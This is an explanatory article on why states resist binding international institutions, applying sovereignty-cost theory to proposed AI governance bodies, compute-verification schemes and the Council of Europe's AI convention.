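# Sovereignty costs and state resistance to binding AI institutions

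## What sovereignty costs are and why they lead states to soft law

Sovereignty costs are what a state gives up when it accepts an international commitment. The loss may be small, such as a tariff slightly lower than the government wanted, or serious, such as a foreign court whose rulings override national law. Political scientists and international lawyers use the idea to explain why governments that agree on the need for common action often settle for declarations, guidelines and consultative bodies instead of a binding treaty and an institution to enforce it. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where proposals range from voluntary UN panels to an agency with powers of inspection.

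Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard account in a 2000 article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith later applied to AI. Abbott and Snidal treat weak agreements as a deliberate choice. A state compares the benefits of a strong agreement with its costs, which include lost sovereignty.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Their vocabulary comes from a companion article. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses "legalization" for the degree to which an arrangement has the features of law, measured on three dimensions. *Obligation* is how far a commitment legally binds the states that accept it, so that other states can judge their conduct by the general rules and procedures of international law. *Precision* is how exactly the rules say what they require, allow or forbid. *Delegation* is the authority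 states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Abbott and Snidal use a letter code to rate an arrangement's obligation, precision and delegation. A capital letter stands for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, which is not necessarily zero. Fully hard law is therefore {O,P,D}. For delegation, a body in which member states only consult and bargain gets a dash, and one that gathers information, monitors members or offers nonbinding arbitration gets a small d. Strong courts and agencies with independent administrative power get a capital D.

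The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water makes a simple example. It is legally binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no legal authority to anyone, which gives {O,P,-}. (One could argue for a small o. The treaty lets a party withdraw if that party decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and each party is the judge of its own case. Abbott and colleagues nonetheless score US–Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation, and they point out that the drafters added the clause to limit what might have looked like an unconditional right to leave.)

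Hard law, in this scheme, imposes binding obligations that are precise, or that a court or regulator can make precise, and gives a third party authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law begins when an arrangement is weaker on any of these three dimensions. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) note in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that many lawyers instead call an agreement soft only if it does not bind. Those lawyers would call the test ban treaty hard law, whereas Abbott and Snidal would call it somewhat soft. Under their scheme, a government moves towards soft law when it accepts a binding rule but refuses to let an international body police it.

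### What hard law buys and what it costs

A government makes its commitments more credible by signing a hard agreement. Breaking a binding promise has worse consequences than breaking an informal one, because injured states can bring legal claims or impose sanctions and other governments will trust the offender less in future. Where a treaty takes effect in domestic law, people inside the country can also use the law to hold their government to it. As evidence that reputation matters, Abbott and Snidal point to the nineteenth-century United States, which frequently broke its treaties with Native American tribes and worked to set them apart from its agreements with European countries. The effort suggests that breaking the tribal treaties would otherwise have made its agreements with European countries less credible.

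Hard law also makes it easier to deal with questions that arise after a treaty is signed. No treaty covers every case, and economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. A court or council with authority over the text can fill the gaps without new negotiations. Shaffer and Pollack give the example of the World Trade Organization, whose committees, dispute panels and Appellate Body provided a standing forum for interpreting, applying and extending the rules, which made later dealings between members easier. States have the most reason to want these benefits when the gains from cooperation are large and cheating is both tempting and harmful.

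States give up some freedom in return for these gains, and Abbott and Snidal rank the losses by severity. In a passage that Hathaway (2008) quotes in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, they place "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" at the bottom, "loss of authority over decisionmaking in an issue-area" in the middle, and "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty" at the top. Hathaway gives examples that fit the upper two levels. States lose authority over an issue-area under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, because two-thirds of the parties can vote to change which substances the treaty controls and by how much, and the vote binds the states that opposed it. The European Court of Justice went further when it ruled that Community law prevails over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, two principles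 that were not in the founding treaty.

Sovereignty costs depend on the subject. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, draw on Abbott and Snidal to argue that these costs are highest when delegation affects a state's territory or its relations with its own citizens. They are especially high for security because it concerns the state's survival, and monitoring that involves physically entering a country may also reduce its autonomy. They are lower for rules on outer space or international waters because no government had full control there.

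Sovereignty costs also depend on the state. The Dominican Republic and Iran in theory accept the same limits on nuclear weapons by delegating to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only Iran gives up something it might otherwise have pursued. Bradley and Kelley similarly argue that delegating to the International Criminal Court has higher sovereignty costs for the United States, which regularly conducts significant military operations, than for states that do not. A country also faces greater consequences for a breach if its own courts and agencies enforce international obligations effectively. And the more a state's preferences differ from those of the other members, the more it has to fear from the new body's discretion.

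### The other reasons for soft law

Abbott and Snidal treat sovereignty costs as only one reason states choose soft law. Another is *contracting costs*, the time, effort and political capital needed to negotiate and ratify an agreement. These rise with the number of parties, the distance between their interests and the difficulty of ratification at home. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. States can still follow a treaty that never gets that vote, as they did with the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration disavowed any plan to ratify it, yet both superpowers voluntarily followed its rules for several years.

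Uncertainty also leads states toward soft law. A government that cannot tell how a problem will develop may not want to bind itself to detailed duties. It can instead accept precise but non-binding rules, or binding but general ones, and revise them as it learns. The ozone agreements followed the second approach. The 1985 Vienna Convention was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations, roughly {O,-,-}, and the Montreal Protocol added precise controls two years later.

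Soft law can also be a compromise between strong and weak states. Weaker states may want law because it constrains strong states, which need its protection less and have more freedom to lose. Abbott and Snidal give the example of the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the economic organization of the Soviet bloc, which they code {o,p,-}. From the mid-1950s, Moscow used it to offer Eastern European governments cheap and secure fuel in return for acquiescence, which was a more efficient way of ruling than constant coercion. The low level of legalization left Moscow free to return to force, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

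Invented numbers show how the main costs combine. This is an illustration only; nobody has measured sovereignty costs on such a scale.

| Option | Benefit | Sovereignty cost | Contracting cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard agreement | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Soft agreement | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard agreement with a lower sovereignty cost | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The hard agreement brings twice the benefit of the soft one, but its net benefit after costs is lower, at 2 compared with 3. If its sovereignty cost drops from 6 to 5, the two options tie. If that cost drops to 4, the hard agreement wins, 4 to 3. But if the sovereignty cost stays at 4 and a hostile legislature raises the contracting cost from 2 to 4, the soft agreement wins again, 3 to 2. An observer who sees only the final choice cannot tell which of the two costs decided it.

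### Hathaway's objections

Hathaway traces the earliest apparent use of the term "sovereignty costs" to Robert Pahre's 1994 discussion of the Marshall Plan. Andrew Moravcsik used it in 2000, shortly before Abbott and Snidal, for "the surrender of national discretion" by states that joined the European Convention on Human Rights. He argued that weak democracies pressed for strong European institutions because they hoped to stop later governments from backsliding on human rights. This complicates the idea of a cost, because these states joined in order to limit their own discretion.

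Hathaway argues that Abbott and Snidal define sovereignty costs too broadly. If a difference in outcome alone counts, every international rule that changes what a state does imposes a sovereignty cost, and the word "sovereignty" adds nothing. She prefers a definition based on reduced autonomy, meaning outside intervention in a state's own structure of authority. Under that definition, an agreement that delegates nothing to an international body would impose little or no sovereignty cost.

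She is right that, at the low end of the range, "sovereignty cost" can mean little more than a state not getting its way. But her alternative fits the test ban treaty poorly, because the treaty delegated almost nothing yet took away a military option that the nuclear powers had been using. Bradley and Kelley handle this better by listing two costs, a loss of autonomy and a compromise of the state's preferred policy. The broad definition remains usable if those who apply it state which level of cost they mean.

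Hathaway's other objection is that states delegate authority by consenting to treaties, and can usually take it back. A WTO member, for instance, keeps the right to withdraw. She argues that control hardly counts as external if it lasts only as long as the state agrees to it, and concludes that delegation is often better understood as an exercise of sovereignty than as a loss of it.

She then sets out four limits on this argument, and they are substantial.

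- **Who consents.** The people who ratify a treaty may not be the people who make domestic law. The US House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, so a president and Senate could use one to get round it. Governments facing many domestic veto players are also more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund that "force" policy changes at home.
- **Changing preferences.** A treaty outlives the government that signed it. By Hathaway's count, the 187 states with some form of constitutional regime had adopted entirely new constitutions 261 times since 1960, and their treaty obligations carried over. A few treaties, among them the UN Charter, have no exit clause.
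- **Unintended consequences.** An international body may use its powers in ways that its creators never expected, as the European Court of Justice did. Hathaway considers this perhaps the most important source of tension.
- **Unequal power.** The United States pressed more than a hundred countries into agreements shielding its citizens from the International Criminal Court, and those that refused risked losing American aid. Hathaway still thinks that such pressure rarely compromises consent so far as to undermine a state's sovereignty.

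An American case that Bradley and Kelley recount supports the consent argument but also shows its limits. In the late 1960s the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about consular relations, which mostly concerned matters such as consular immunity. Some thirty years later the court began to apply the same convention to death-penalty cases against foreign nationals. This sharply raised the cost of the commitment, and the United States eventually withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over such disputes, but only after the court had intervened in American criminal procedure.

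States can also find it hard to leave an arrangement when they are legally free to do so. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for commentary on constitutional law, describes this risk for European participants in a US-led framework for semiconductor supply chains that involves no binding treaty. Shared funding, common training standards and the fear of being treated as a less reliable partner would all make it hard to leave. If that is correct, states can lose real freedom under a formally soft arrangement, and their right to withdraw is a poor guide to how much they lose.

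Consent is also limited as an explanation of what governments do, because it affects whether a delegation is legitimate but does not remove the sovereignty costs. A government deciding whether to join must weigh the authority it will lack for as long as it stays. Hathaway accepts this in her discussion of the benefits of delegation, where she asks when they outweigh the sovereignty costs that remain.

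### Soft law without sovereignty costs

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) gives four explanations of soft law that do not depend on a state's attachment to its sovereignty. It uses the narrower definition, under which soft law is nonbinding but still shapes what states expect of one another.

Coordination is the simplest of the four. Once the 27 members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control had agreed on how to inspect ships, none had much reason to deviate, so a nonbinding text was enough.

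Guzman and Meyer's *loss avoidance* theory is based on the fact that when a state breaks a treaty, nobody gains the reputation it loses, whereas damages for breach of contract go to the other party. In their example, Russia violates an arms control agreement with the United States. Russia's promises become less credible everywhere, but the United States gains nothing from that loss of credibility. A harder agreement raises this penalty, which deters more violations but also means that each violation that still occurs causes a larger combined loss for the parties. When the extra loss outweighs the benefit of extra deterrence, the parties do better with soft law.

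Guzman and Meyer's *delegation* theory uses the word in a special sense, to mean leaving a particular state or group of states room to change the rules. States sometimes break a rule to exploit their partners and sometimes to push them towards a better rule. Soft law makes both easier, so it is attractive when circumstances may change and breaches aimed at a better rule are likely to do more good than exploitative ones do harm.

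The last explanation concerns what they call *international common law*, the nonbinding gloss that tribunals and international organizations put on binding rules. A ruling binds only the parties to the dispute, but it changes what everyone expects of every state under the same rule. Governments that want deeper cooperation can therefore create a tribunal and draw reluctant states further than they would have gone in a negotiation. To those reluctant states, this looks much like a sovereignty cost, so on this point the rival theory supports Abbott and Snidal more than it undermines them.

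Guzman and Meyer also doubt some older explanations for soft law. They reject the idea that states choose it because they dislike risk, since an agreement that one state can easily escape is one its partners can easily escape too. They also think scholars have overstated the burden of ratification, because many governments face no serious legislative check on treaties and an American president can often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by using another kind of agreement.

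Loss avoidance and sovereignty costs should lead governments to resist different things. A government worried about wasteful penalties should object to binding obligations and sanctions, but not particularly to inspectors. One worried about sovereignty should object to inspectors and foreign judges even if it fully intends to comply.

### Avoiding a circular explanation

The easiest way to misuse the concept of sovereignty costs is to infer them from a government's refusal to join an institution. An analyst concludes that the costs must have been too high because the government declined, then uses those costs to explain why it declined. No behaviour could count against such an explanation. Abbott and Snidal start from the claim that states often *perceive* legalization as an infringement of their sovereignty, which makes this mistake tempting because outsiders cannot observe a perception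 directly.

Abbott and colleagues defined legalization by the features of rules and left out compliance so that researchers could still ask whether legalization improves compliance. Sovereignty costs likewise need a definition that doesn't depend on whether states join. In 2008, Bradley and Kelley still found a lack of studies explaining why states take part in international delegation. Four signs of sovereignty costs can be checked without knowing whether a state eventually joined.

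An agreement's text shows which powers it transfers. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight kinds of delegated authority: legislative, adjudicative, regulatory, monitoring and enforcement, agenda-setting, research and advice, policy implementation, and the authority to delegate further. They expect the greatest shift of decision-making from binding legislation that needs no national ratification and from court rulings with direct effect in domestic law. A body that only advises shifts much less, although it too gains a platform from which to influence national debates. Definitions of delegation differ. Abbott and colleagues score the Montreal Protocol low on delegation because no third party has significant authority to implement it, whereas Bradley and Kelley also count authority that states hand to a collective of states, such as the power to tighten the protocol's controls by a two-thirds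 vote.

Sovereignty costs also depend on whether outsiders may enter a state's territory and facilities or demand confidential information, and whether the state can refuse. Exit rights matter too. Some treaties allow withdrawal at any time, others only after a fixed number of years, and a few not at all. The semiconductor case suggests that money and standards can also make it hard for a state to leave, so the withdrawal clause alone doesn't show how free a state is to do so.

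If a government demands exemptions that protect the authority it claims to be worried about, that suggests its concern about sovereignty is real. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense", which Abbott and colleagues interpret as an attempt to limit what the court could decide for itself. This is the weakest of the four signs, because a government may also ask for exemptions as a bargaining tactic or to please an industry at home. It is more useful once the other side makes concessions. If negotiators drop the inspections, allow an easy exit and grant the exemptions, the government would lose less authority on every measure. If it still refuses, it either has some other reason or objects to the content of the rule itself. In the second case, only the lowest level of sovereignty cost remains,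 and it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary disagreement about policy.

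## Proposals for an international AI agency with powers of inspection

An international agency that inspected AI data centres would bring foreign officials into a country to examine technology with military uses, so sovereignty costs should matter here if they matter anywhere in AI governance. Researchers have published detailed designs for such an agency, but no government has yet had to accept or reject one in a treaty negotiation. The designs therefore show what states would give up and where the drafters expect resistance, but not how governments would respond.

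### Starting informally

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, applied Abbott and Snidal's trade-offs to a proposed International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They expect states to be reluctant at first to delegate decisions to an outside body, because weaponized AI and some kinds of data mining affect national security, where sovereignty costs are particularly high. Although they see no international consensus for an organization with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, they argue that one would suit the problem better, because AI also changes countries' competitive positions, which gives governments a strong incentive to cheat, and weaker countries may lack the expertise to catch them.

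One proposal is to start with an informal intergovernmental organization, based on a shared understanding instead of a treaty and with little permanent administrative structure. It would be hosted by a neutral country and issue nonbinding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Its supporters advise starting early, before governments adopt conflicting national policies that would be politically painful to undo. They say more binding law might follow, but point out that some international bodies work well without it.

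Erdélyi and Goldsmith's advice to start soft is sensible, but it is weak evidence of how much sovereignty costs matter. Of the six trade-offs they consider, only delegation and the control of information are mainly about sovereignty. The others concern uncertainty about a new technology, the difficulty of getting very different states to agree, and how much administration a young organization needs. These also favour a soft start, so the advice would probably be the same even if sovereignty costs were zero.

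### An "IAEA for AI" in five phases

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The proposed agency would set safety and security standards for the largest AI models, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits.

The first three phases place almost no binding obligations on states. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, test new advanced models and share the results, while regular AI summits bring national rules closer together. In the fourth phase the agency begins monitoring, at first by checking whether companies have published what they promised. Trial inspections of data centres come last, and Belfield calls them a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA settled its own model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen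 years after its founding.

A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency's standards their binding force. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the standards. The agency would help shape the standards and monitor compliance, while member governments would control the exports. The agency's inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring equipment.

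The agency's outline gives no terms for withdrawal. A state that left would lose access to new chips, and a stockpile would not help for long because chips become outdated within a few years or even months. As with the semiconductor framework that Verfassungsblog described, leaving could seriously disadvantage a state whatever the legal text allowed.

Belfield expects an agency made up of US allies, probably without China. The obstacles to Chinese membership include general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Leaving China out would lower the sovereignty costs for members, since inspectors from friendly states are less threatening. However, the agency would then not inspect China, whose AI programme worries many of the members most.

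### The draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement, with exact limits set out in fifteen draft articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

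The draft limits training by the number of calculations used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, and requires approval for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. States must also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so an undeclared cluster within the limit would be too slow to be of much use for banned training.

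An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, runs the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council approves chip transfers, sets verification methods and proposes changes to the limits. In urgent cases, its director-general can change some limits for thirty days without waiting for the Council's approval. The Council can also amend the agreement, and amendments take effect for every party once the Council's members agree. Two governments could therefore bind all the others, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires the agreement of two-thirds of the parties.

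The draft provides for continuous on-site verification, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. A developer planning a training run in the approval range must disclose all its training code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval before the run begins. Either may refuse, so a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

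A state may withdraw on the same "supreme interests" grounds as under the 1963 test ban treaty, with twelve months' notice. It must then surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include sabotage and military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. Hathaway's argument that states can usually take back delegated authority applies only weakly here, because a state that withdrew would regain its legal independence but lack the chips and equipment to make use of it.

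On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the proposals come out roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| International Artificial Intelligence Organization, at the start | {-,p,-} | Guidelines and standards without binding force |
| International AI Agency, first three phases | {-,p,-} | Shared testing and summit commitments |
| International AI Agency with inspections and the chip treaty | {O,P,d} | Binding export rule; the agency monitors, but governments control exports |
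| Draft superintelligence agreement, for the United States and China | {O,P,d} | Exact limits, but each has a veto over the technical body |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, for other parties | {O,P,D} | Exact limits that others can change without their consent |

The small d for the United States and China understates what they would give up. Abbott and Snidal's scale measures authority given to third parties, but the inspector who can block an American training run represents a rival government, so the scale misses this loss. The vetoes do protect both countries a great deal. A challenge inspection (a visit to a site suspected of a violation) needs consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues call the two countries essential stakeholders whose strategic interests the agreement must accommodate.

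### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a private company owns a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in a state that has joined such an agreement. The steps below combine the draft's rules with the methods in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

1. **Declaration.** The company reports the location, type and serial numbers of its chips to its government, which passes them on. The company loses control of commercial information. The government gives foreigners a map of its computing power, which a hostile state could use to choose targets.
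2. **Entry.** Inspectors cross the border and travel to the site, which the draft suggests should be within 12 hours of an international airport. This is the cost to territorial control. In a challenge inspection the state has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.
3. **Counting.** The inspectors pick serial numbers at random and check that those chips are present. They also see how the company arranges its racks, cooling and networks, some of which may be a trade secret. They may leave cameras behind, and the exposure then continues after they go home.
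4. **Checking use.** A chip in the right place may still be doing something forbidden. Inspectors can compare the operator's records with power use, or have part of a declared job run again on computers that both sides trust. This step poses the greatest risk to secrets, because it can involve training data, code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. **Decision.** If the evidence does not satisfy them, the inspectors can withhold approval for a training run. The technical body can order a pause or have the chips switched off. An outside authority is now deciding what a domestic firm may do with its own property.

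Companies already face similar inspections at home. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. A firm might find an international inspector no more disruptive than a national one, but its government would no longer control the inspector. Steps 2 and 5 therefore mostly burden the state, while steps 3 and 4 also give industry its own reason to object.

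### Making inspections less intrusive

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by the access they need. The least intrusive are "national technical means", which a state can use without the other side's permission. They include satellite images, estimates of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. The monitored state can evade them by building underground, placing a data centre inside a power plant or making its own chips. Other methods depend on access for inspectors or on special features in the chips.

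Technology can replace some of the access that inspectors would otherwise need. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspection can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. Better monitoring equipment would therefore lower the sovereignty costs of the same rule.

An agency could check a chip's location remotely, without sending inspectors into the country, and the state would reveal only the chip's approximate position. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. But the check does not show what the chip is computing. It also relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated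 that chips secure enough to resist a capable state were at least two years away.

Remote checks can also test whether chips are in use. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, so needs a further check to tell a forbidden job from a harmless one.

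Inspecting a random sample exposes less of a site than inspecting everything, but it can miss small violations. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips has secretly moved 500 of them. Inspectors who check 60 serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95. If only 100 are gone, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors need about 300 checks to bring it back to 95%. At the speeds assumed in the draft agreement, 100 H100s would still pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about four months. Sampling also cannot find chips that nobody declared.

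Military sites are harder to inspect without exposing secrets. States could keep commercial AI chips away from these sites, so that inspectors visiting the chips would not see military work. The draft agreement also allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues say that this would make the agreement more acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but they worry that other parties may see it as unfair. It would also provide less assurance, which is a serious loss because a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so where inspection is lightest.

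Another option is to certify governments instead of inspecting data centres. Belfield contrasts the International AI Agency with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organization that would monitor whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Each government would inspect its own companies, and outsiders would check whether its regulatory system was good enough. This removes most of the foreign presence and works well against careless companies, but it works badly if the government itself is hiding something.

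*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the technical options, identifies six separate layers of checks and concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI without giving away sensitive information. Three layers rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these with little preparation, though how well they would work is unclear. The other three rely on features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so for now a government that wants strong assurance has to ask for more access.

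### What the INF and START I treaties show

States have sometimes accepted foreign inspectors at their most sensitive sites. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles and to allow thirteen years of inspections. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in total. Inspectors could also watch the gates of a former missile plant around the clock. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases x-ray it, as Scher and colleagues recount.

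The 1991 START I treaty went further, limiting each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which required each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Verification included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The two sides also shared military secrets by exchanging almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. The later New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, a precedent that Wasil and colleagues cite for AI. The draft superintelligence agreement would cap challenge inspections at a similar number, 20 a year in each country, but would also require continuous monitoring of data centres.

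Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national technical means, as Belfield notes. Soviet missile plants were about as sensitive in 1987 as in 1972, so the likelier explanation for Moscow's later acceptance of inspection is that Mikhail Gorbachev's government valued an agreement more than its predecessors had. One could reply that Gorbachev perceived lower sovereignty costs, but without separate evidence that would repeat the earlier circular argument.

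Several features made these inspections easier to accept. They were reciprocal, so each side gained as much access as it gave. Quotas limited their number, and the INF inspections had an end date. They dealt with large objects that inspectors could count, weigh or measure without learning how to build them. The two governments also carried out the verification themselves. INF and START I therefore show that rivals will sometimes accept intrusive inspections, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals will accept an independent agency with authority over them, because neither treaty created one.

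The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for delegation. It has an international inspectorate and allows challenge inspections, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. But Belfield writes that in the same decade the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Both proposals involved foreign inspectors on American soil, so territorial sovereignty alone cannot explain why the second met this resistance.

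AI meets some of these conditions. The United States and China could inspect each other on equal terms, although other countries would have to open their data centres without getting the same rights. Chips can be counted, and Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 of them hard to hide. But a rule on training concerns what the chips are doing, and from outside a data centre, power use, heat and network traffic give only limited evidence of that.

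Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. Unlike a missile inspector, who cannot build a missile from knowing its weight, an AI inspector who copies a model's weights has the model. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, judges that China could not accept outside access to weights. Baker and colleagues note that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. A single AI leak could both create security risks and expose trade secrets.

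The superpowers also wanted the limits their inspectors checked. Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If they are right, even a perfectly unobtrusive inspection system would not have produced an agreement, because neither government wanted the rule it would verify.

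## Two attempts at binding rules: the Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have gone further towards binding AI rules in two other negotiations. One produced a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The other concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and its participants decided in November 2026 to continue working until 2028. Inspection is not the main issue in either, so they show how governments respond to rules that might bind them but would give outsiders little authority.

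### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it covers AI systems from design to retirement. Parties must have measures to protect privacy, equality, human dignity and democratic processes. People affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Parties must also provide for risk assessment and consider whether to ban certain uses, although each decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

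Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the word "maintain" makes them much easier to accept because a government may comply through laws it already has. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms this and adds that administrative measures, guidance or court decisions can be enough. It also states that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations. A state that already forbids discrimination is mostly promising to keep forbidding it when AI is involved. States need only "seek to ensure" that people are told when they are dealing with a machine, "as appropriate for the context".

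The convention's follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It can recommend how to interpret the convention and help parties settle disputes amicably. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention creates no new court, so parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave at any time by giving notice, which takes effect after about three months. The draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, would require a departing party to give twelve months' notice and surrender chips.

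On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the treaty rates about {O,-,-}, the same as the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It is legally binding, but its duties are general and the parties themselves run the follow-up body, so it is soft law as Abbott and Snidal use the term. The reporting duty might justify a small d, and the more detailed articles on remedies and risk management might justify a small p. Council of Europe members also have less to lose by joining than other countries, because they already answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which can hear complaints involving AI under the older human rights convention. The United States, Canada and Japan, which also took part in the negotiations, are not subject to that court.

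### Who wanted the exemptions

The convention excludes national defence, in wording taken almost unchanged from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which places defence outside the organization's remit. Defence is governments' most sensitive authority, so the exclusion may well reflect sovereignty costs. If so, governments made that decision 75 years before the convention, and it reveals little about AI.

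A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. In a recital published by EU Monitor, the EU explains that it accepts this exemption because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and adds that its own AI Act has a similar exclusion. This is a concern about the authority that member states withhold from the EU. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the convention's caveats raise serious questions about whether anyone can enforce it.

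The most contested exemption concerned private companies. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, they must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A party can change its choice at any time, but it remains bound by its existing human rights obligations.

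Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reported in January 2024 that the United States was leading an attempt to exempt the private sector, which the European Commission was resisting. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had wanted private actors covered since 2020. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". The final wording on private actors is a compromise between the two sides.

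Industry interests are an obvious explanation for the American position, since the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies, but there are others. In 2024 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and a duty to regulate companies would have made ratification harder, which is a contracting cost. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. Human rights treaties traditionally bind states, and cover companies through each state's duty to protect people from them. Ukraine, which has no large AI companies to protect, also chose "other appropriate measures" in its declaration, recorded on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website. So governments have other reasons to choose the flexible option.

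### Signed by many, ratified by few

Albania became the 21st signatory to the convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed under President Biden on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

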